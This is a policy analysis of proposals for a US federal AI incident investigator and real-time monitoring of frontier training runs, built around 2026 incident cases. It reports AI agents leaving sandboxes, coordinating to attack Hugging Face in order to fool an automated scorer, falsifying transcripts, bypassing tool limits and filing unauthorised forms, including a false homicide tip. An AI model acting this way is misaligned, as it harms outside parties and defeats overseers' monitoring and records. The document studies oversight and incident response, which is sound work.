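# Should the US government create a federal AI incident investigator and monitor frontier training runs in real time?

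## What is proposed, and what the government does now

Two proposals would give the US government a closer view of how companies build artificial intelligence. The first is a federal investigator that, after a serious AI incident, could demand documents, computer records and testimony, establish what happened and why, and recommend changes. The second is real-time monitoring of frontier training runs, in which someone outside the company observes a new model being trained, early enough to act on what they see. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a training run is the computation that produces it. The companies that carry out these runs, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

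Neither arrangement exists as of December 2026. The government has a small testing centre that works by voluntary agreement, a White House task force without statutory powers, and promises from six companies.

The question became urgent over the summer and autumn of 2026. An OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that in September a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning, and that days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,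 urged the industry to slow down. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The executive suspects the true figure is above 80, but that is a personal tally by someone whose company sells security.

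### The stages of a training run

A training run starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, computer code and other data, and the model predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions more accurate. Pretraining takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. During this stage, the model has no tools and only predicts stored data, so it cannot act on the outside world.

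In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers needs little equipment, but training an agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, requires a command line, files, a web browser and perhaps a network connection. Developers put these tools in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and run many attempts in parallel. This is the first point in training at which the model can act, and if the sandbox has a gap, its actions can reach real systems.

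In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He says penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Christiano headed safety at the government's testing centre from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If he is right, reinforcement learning is the part of a training run that an outside observer would most want to see.

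Internal testing overlaps with training because developers save copies of the model during training, test them, and then go back to adjusting the weights. Testers give the model hard tasks to find out what it can do, sometimes with its safeguards reduced. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode itself, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). TechRadar describes other Anthropic cases in which the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

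Internal use comes last. Staff use the new model for the developer's own work, such as writing code, running experiments and preparing the next model, often before the public can use it. The developer can limit the model's permissions and log its actions, but the work requires access to real systems, so a mistake can do damage without a sandbox failing first.

Strictly speaking, a training run ends when the weights are final, so it excludes internal use and much of the testing. An observer who saw only the training computation would probably have missed the visa applications. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the government's standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise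 its operator's limits or human oversight. This definition is broader than a training run because it covers development, evaluation and use. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

### Investigator, monitor, regulator, prosecutor

Public debate often conflates four jobs that older industries keep at least partly separate: investigating, regulating, prosecuting and monitoring. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine the airline or change the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates by writing binding safety rules and certifying aircraft. The Justice Department prosecutes any crimes. A monitor watches the work as it happens and raises the alarm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors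 do this at power plants, and the commission also regulates those plants, so one agency can do both jobs.

Sharing can discourage candor, though. An engineer who expects charges will talk to a lawyer before explaining what went wrong, and a company that expects a fine will word its report carefully. An investigator without power to punish can hope for franker answers. People harmed by an incident may find that unsatisfying, but they can still turn to the courts and prosecutors.

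The government has so far not clearly separated these roles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House task force on AI, said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reported. He also wanted a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and companies. It is hard for the same officials to police companies and have candid talks with them. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the Federal Bureau of Investigation, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. That group is also the department's main point of contact with Clayton's, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which puts prosecutors in regular touch with the officials designing the incident reporting system.

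The proposals for an investigator and for real-time monitoring concern two of the four jobs, and they make different demands on the government.

| | Federal investigator | Real-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After an incident or near miss | During a run, before anyone knows whether something will go wrong |
| Information | Logs, saved copies of the model, internal messages and interviews about one event | A continuing supply of test results, training measurements and records of agents' actions |
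| Power | To compel evidence and publish findings | To enter and observe, plus some means to warn, delay or stop |
| Workload | Rises and falls with the number of incidents | Steady for as long as a run lasts |
| Likely blind spot | Events that nobody notices or reports | Signals that nobody yet knows how to read |

Congress could adopt either proposal without the other. An investigator can work from preserved records and witnesses, as crash investigators do, even if no one monitored the training run. Monitors can warn a developer's management or a regulator even if there is no investigator. There is still a reason to have both eventually, since an investigator could use monitors' records as evidence and monitors could learn from an investigator's findings what to look for.

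Monitoring is also more intrusive than investigation. An investigator demands information about a specific event, while a monitor needs standing access to a company's most valuable secrets when the company may have done nothing wrong, so monitoring needs a stronger justification. But an investigation comes too late to prevent the first accident of its kind. How much that matters depends on how bad a first accident could be, which is one of the main points on which supporters and sceptics of monitoring disagree.

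Investigators and monitors would both need one kind of information, the full sequence of an AI agent's steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, shows why the outcome alone is not enough with the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking may find nothing wrong even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way.

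### Federal arrangements in December 2026

The federal body closest to the technology is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute following a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and gave it its present name in the autumn of 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI in general.

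CAISSI is the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its job is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, helps to develop voluntary standards and represents US interests against burdensome regulation abroad. Its mandate does not include investigating incidents or observing training, and gives it no power to compel anyone.

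The centre has early access to finished or nearly finished models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate unreleased models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated older agreements. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported more than 40 completed assessments and noted that developers sometimes hand over versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can probe for dangerous abilities. Few outsiders have similar access, but the developer decides when to hand a model over, and the agreements concern evaluation before release. A model that misbehaves during reinforcement learning, or in the developer's own tests, may do so long before the centre sees it. The security review for advanced models that the government introduced in August is voluntary too, and The Straits Times described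 its parameters as unclear.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press reported in November that the centre, which is small and has no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research. It did co-write the October guidance on control incidents, so it seems to have stopped publishing only its assessments of models.

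The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, sits above CAISSI. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are vice chair Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

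Its job is to coordinate the administration's AI strategy and to recommend within 120 days how to oversee the technology. Accounts differ on when the 120 days began. MeriTalk counts from the force's establishment on 4 October, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from the first formal meeting on 15 October, when the members adopted a charter, which would make it 12 February. At that meeting the force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. The force discussed no new laws or rules there.

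The force has moved fastest on incident reporting. In early October it declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then put Michael in charge of designing a process for this. No new law backed this requirement. The guidance on control incidents followed on 16 October, and all ten of its practices are voluntary. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it leaves the decision to start or resume a training run with the developer's own senior leadership. Clayton has said that the force is considering mandatory reporting, and on 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards.

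Trump and six companies also signed an accord in late September, a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Deadlines followed on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company promised to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January deadline.

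These auditors are the closest the government has come to obtaining outside monitoring. If they arrive on time and see training as it happens, they could do part of what the proposed real-time monitoring is meant to do. However, the companies will choose the auditors, and the milestones listed by Reuters don't give the government a right to see their findings. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the companies at the meeting.

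### Four tests

Either proposal is worth adopting only if it gives the government information it would not otherwise get from voluntary disclosure, CAISI's evaluations, the new auditors or independent researchers. The measure must also be lawful. The government needs a statute to compel access to a private company's records and computers, and it must respect the constitutional limits on searches. It would also need staff who can interpret a training run, but such people are scarce and developers are competing to hire them.

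The remaining test is whether the measure would last. A body that learns from accidents needs years to build up cases, methods and trust, but AI policy has changed sharply between administrations and within the present one. The government's testing centre has had three names in about three years, and no statute protects it or the Super Intelligence Force.

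## What outside investigators could learn about the Hugging Face hack

In August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Their inquiry is the best evidence of how much an investigator can learn without legal powers. Their 91-page report describes the agents' behaviour in detail but includes little about the decisions of the people running them. Some of the gaps came from the terms of the inquiry, and a subpoena (a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony) could have closed them. Others came from the size and condition of the evidence, and a federal investigator would face them too.

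### The attack

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and some reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, these agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, ran their own code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

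OpenAI did not know this was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The company promised to publish a technical report when the investigation was finished.

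### Six days at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt set out the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

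OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The team had seven questions to answer:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how their reasoning developed
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed

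OpenAI had asked for the last of these.

The team worked from a copy of the agents' improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording everything one agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. The researchers also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI employees, but they could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

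METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000, to analyse the evidence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, except where the text notes a cut. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, whereas the private version had more than 100.

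OpenAI originally planned for a single visit. Each later visit changed what the team could conclude.

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | A second draft, based on roughly 30% of the agents' activity |
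| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had | Coverage of slightly more than 90%, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

The team had asked for broader data on 3 August but offered to go ahead without it if they could clearly disclose the gap in the report. OpenAI at first accepted that offer, saying that assembling a complete set would take much longer. It decided to provide the broader data after the team warned in the second draft that important events might be missing. Otherwise, the published report would not have covered the falsified records.

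### What the inquiry found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that doing so was outside their task and unethical. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. The team searched the transcripts for attempts to warn a human and found none, though in between three and six cases an agent briefly considered it.

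Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but within hours of finding one another the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had. Better protection for the answers would therefore have done little to prevent the attack.

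The two reports largely agree on the underlying cause. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The outside report added a good deal to what OpenAI disclosed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) considers the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's, which it says mostly confirmed what was already known and reflected little on decision-making or safety culture. The same blog's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* criticizes OpenAI for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. *OpenAI,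 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's report contained code and system evidence while OpenAI's was almost all text.

### Gaps that legal power could close

The largest gap came from the investigation's narrow scope rather than any technical limit. The team could not examine the improvised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Its remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether the company's response was adequate.

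OpenAI's report suggests what a wider inquiry might have pursued. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

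An accident investigator would want to know who heard about the May observations, why the June run continued and who approved the restart. The outside team had no mandate to judge any of this. A federal investigator could demand the internal messages and question the people involved under oath.

Compulsion has drawbacks, however. The team described the OpenAI researchers who spoke to it as forthcoming, and they might have been more guarded if compelled to talk. Even with compulsion, legal privilege might keep some evidence out of reach. The security company CrowdStrike and other experts assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, and companies often argue that work done for their lawyers is privileged.

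The research model is a harder case. Without it, the team could not rerun the test with different instructions or solvable tasks to see what changed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI moved the model's weights to restricted storage, so these experiments may still be possible. But an ordinary subpoena for documents might not oblige a company to run a model, especially one that has already broken out of its test environment. Congress would probably have to explicitly authorise supervised experiments, which would also need safeguards.

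Legal power would also let a federal investigator see the unredacted material and decide for itself what to publish. It would still have to protect trade secrets, so the public might not see many more quotations than it did.

METR also depends on good relations with developers. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator that didn't need an invitation would not have this concern.

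### Gaps that any investigator would face

Some of the evidence no longer existed. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset and erased recent activity, and some transcripts broke off early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Most estimates appear accurate to within minutes, but a few could be off by hours. A subpoena cannot recover records that nobody kept, but an investigator could use one to request logs from the outside services through which the agents exchanged messages.

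At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed made-up results because agents had tampered with the system that carried out their commands. Every case the team found was a small, obvious test, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. The team cannot rule out subtler tampering that it missed. It is also not certain that the message board was intact when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access that would have made editing easier, though the team thinks significant changes are unlikely.

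This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, or OpenAI may mean only attempts to rewrite past entries, which the outside team did not see succeed either. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the discrepancy remained. The discrepancy matters because monitors would rely on the same kinds of records. An investigator with legal powers could not undo the tampering, but it could obtain both sets of logs and compare them with records the agents had not touched, such as Hugging Face's.

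The most awkward problem was the volume of evidence. There were 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and three people could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. Time's coverage focused on the team's dependence on the model (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

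The AI analysts overlooked data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given it a harmless-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. The authors found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one.

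Even with legal power, a federal investigator would also have too much evidence to read without AI. But with months instead of six days, people could read far more of the transcripts themselves. The investigator could also give the same transcripts to models from several developers and have staff examine the points on which the models disagreed.

It would also need funding. The $400,000 covered only model use for one incident. The team could spend it that quickly only because OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

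### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Some readers refused to call the inquiry independent. OpenAI had set the dates, whereas an airline cannot choose which days of a crash investigation are off limits. OpenAI had also agreed the list of questions, supplied the evidence and held the right to redact. It could have withdrawn its cooperation at any time or declined to invite anyone after the next incident.

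These criticisms of the terms are correct, but OpenAI behaved better than the terms required. It invited the team back twice after drafts that pointed out gaps in the evidence, and the last visit exposed tampering that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team saw no sign of redaction. It also published its own report on the same day, which disclosed the warnings it had missed in May and June and the later compromise of its own systems. This conduct is evidence against the charge that the exercise was a cover-up.

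However, the circumstances were unusually favourable to cooperation. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, so OpenAI could hardly stay silent, and other AI executives were publicly demanding details. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of a computing cluster at OpenAI and obtained credentials for other internal services. This compromise had no outside victim to announce it. It was arguably as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face, but the outside inquiry did not cover it because it fell outside the dates OpenAI had chosen.

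METR told Forlini that the access it received "sets an excellent precedent", and it may encourage other developers to give outside investigators similar access. They don't have to, and a developer has less reason to if the incident stays inside its own network. A power to compel evidence would add the most in those cases.

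## How incidents are reported and evidence is preserved

Before an investigator can open a case, someone has to notice that an AI agent misbehaved, decide that the behaviour was serious enough to report, and tell the government while the records still exist. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the misbehaviour.

### From event to discovery

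On 18 July, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police later found the tip among the site's spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

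The police department says Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police nine days later, on 7 October (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports that Anthropic notified them on 8 October, the day the two sides met, after finishing a technical review. The police called the delay unacceptable.

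A reporting deadline normally runs from discovery, so it could have shortened only the nine days between discovery and notice. A seven-day rule would have brought the notice forward by two days, and a 72-hour rule by six. To shorten the 72 days before discovery, Anthropic would have had to search its records sooner.

The model filed one of the 20 visa applications in May and the other 19 in August, a State Department official said in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reports in *Incydent z AI* that Anthropic discovered the whole series in late September, about four months after the first application.

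Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other cases, all with minimal effects outside the company. Models used a flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to bypass limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but it did not publish the organisations' names, partly because they asked it not to. A federal investigator would need those names, so it could not rely on public disclosures alone.

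Anthropic found these cases by searching its own transcripts, and its first search missed one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three break-ins at outside organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside review by METR, staff came across a batch that the scan had overlooked. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. That search found no further case as serious as the four break-ins.

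Sometimes the victim notices an incident first but cannot tell who is responsible. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new signups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating.

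In other cases the developer knew about an incident but delayed reporting it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports two such delays. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. A reporting deadline could have made a large difference to the Australian government, but it might have done less about Google's delay, because most reporting laws require notice to an agency, not to the public.

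### Thresholds and deadlines

No federal law clearly requires developers to report a breakout. Existing rules and the main proposals differ more in what they cover than in how fast a company must act.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases means death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
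| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force | A "serious incident", such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and specified dangerous capabilities | Seven days from discovery; for the gravest cases, the Commerce Department must tell congressional leaders within 48 hours |
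| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None |

Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour reporting window as New York's, also taking effect in 2027. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how high California's reporting threshold is. State officials said that the attack did not meet it, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank. The wording of SB 53 makes their answer understandable. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the law lists, two involve death or bodily injury, either because a developer lost control of a model or because someone stole or altered its weights. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a scale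 of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No incident that developers have disclosed comes near that scale, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes.

The remaining category comes closest. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but as far as the outside researchers could tell, the target was an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could also argue that copying four code repositories is weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties. A reasonable reply is that hundreds of agents joining an attack no one ordered does demonstrate a higher risk. The law leaves that judgment initially to the developer, which decides whether to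 file.

European law is not much clearer. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report at all, since the attack caused none of the harms listed in the act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding.

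Both the state laws and the EU act define an incident mainly by the harm it causes, so the duty to report depends partly on luck. An escape that shuts down a hospital is reportable, but the same escape may not be if it reaches a website for programmers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also starts from effects but includes events that could have caused harm and did not. The federal practices from NIST, NSA and CISA instead define a control incident by what the agent did, whether or not it affected anyone outside the developer. They exclude cases where an outsider tricked the agent into acting, because the agent was then following someone's instructions.

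This definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the visa applications. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify, because no instruction forbade the model to submit the form. The definition includes "implicit" limits, and most people would agree that a ban on inventing evidence about a murder is one of them. But a company that wanted to avoid reporting the incident could dispute that.

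Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June 2026, also focuses on behaviour and capabilities. The Commerce Department would decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Developers would file a first report within seven days and add details later, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reporting in two stages addresses the kind of delay OpenAI acknowledged when it apologised to Australia, admitting that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own inquiry. If a first report can be incomplete, there is little reason to allow more than a few days for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed 24 hours for incidents that threaten national security.

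Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which also includes incident reporting.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for this is strong, since nearly everything that went wrong in 2026 happened before release or inside a developer. But the volume would be hard to handle. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and models work around obstacles instead of stopping often enough that Anthropic has a name for it, "persistence". If each such event required its own report, the few that mattered could get lost among the rest. The federal practices call for developers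 to set severity scores, but the agencies have left a common scale for future work. California officials also still have to decide how to sort the reports they receive, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. A sensible compromise would be to require prompt notice when an agent leaves its sandbox or interferes with monitoring, and periodic summaries of everything milder.

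### What developers need to keep

Anthropic found the January break-in only because it still had the transcripts in August. If it had deleted them after six months, the case would probably have stayed unknown. A rule that requires companies to preserve evidence only after they discover an incident takes effect too late for the incidents that take longest to find.

Under the federal practices, a developer should save the model's weights, copies from earlier in training, the environments in which the agents worked, sandbox and network logs, and the actions that safeguards rejected, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The logs should be timestamped, resistant to tampering, and complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Agents should have no access to the logs.

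With the weights and the original environment, investigators could do the reruns that the researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry could not. Copies of the model from earlier in training can show when a behaviour first appeared. Rejected actions show what an agent tried and failed to do, and are often the only trace of a near miss. Network logs come from equipment outside the sandbox, so investigators can use them to check transcripts that an agent may have falsified. The practices also recommend that people verify key facts and that developers cross-check the analysis with models from outside the family that caused the incident.

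The guidance tells developers to keep the weights and environments only "to the extent necessary" for an investigation, and the developer decides how much that is. It also tells companies to rebuild compromised environments and revoke stolen credentials. They should do this quickly, but an engineer who rebuilds a server before copying it may erase the only record of how the agent got in. The practices are voluntary, so a company can keep no evidence without breaking any rule.

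For these reasons, GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Congress could require developers to keep all agent transcripts for a minimum period, perhaps a year, and to preserve everything relevant as soon as they suspect an incident. But the National Law Review warns that saving so much may conflict with companies' deletion schedules and with privacy rules that require them to hold as little personal data as possible. Keeping the weights of a model that has already attacked someone is also dangerous, because a thief could run them. Restricted storage, which OpenAI chose for its research model, seems a reasonable answer, provided an investigator can later get permission to use what is stored.

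GovAI also calls for more reliable agent attribution, which means tracing an action on someone else's network to the developer behind it, and ideally to the model and test run. Without this, a victim such as RubyGems may not know whom to contact, and the developer may not know that it has anything to report. Developers could send all their agents' traffic through a gateway they monitor, as the federal practices suggest, and keep a list of the addresses it uses. Outsiders could then match an attack to a developer in minutes. This method works worst when an agent has escaped and found its own route to the internet, so it would need to be supplemented by records from the victim's side.

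### Candour and liability

A useful incident report states what failed, when staff knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that these details are just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. The National Law Review article advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the results confidential. The federal practices do not mention legal privilege. A company that follows the article's advice may know exactly what went wrong but tell the government only the minimum.

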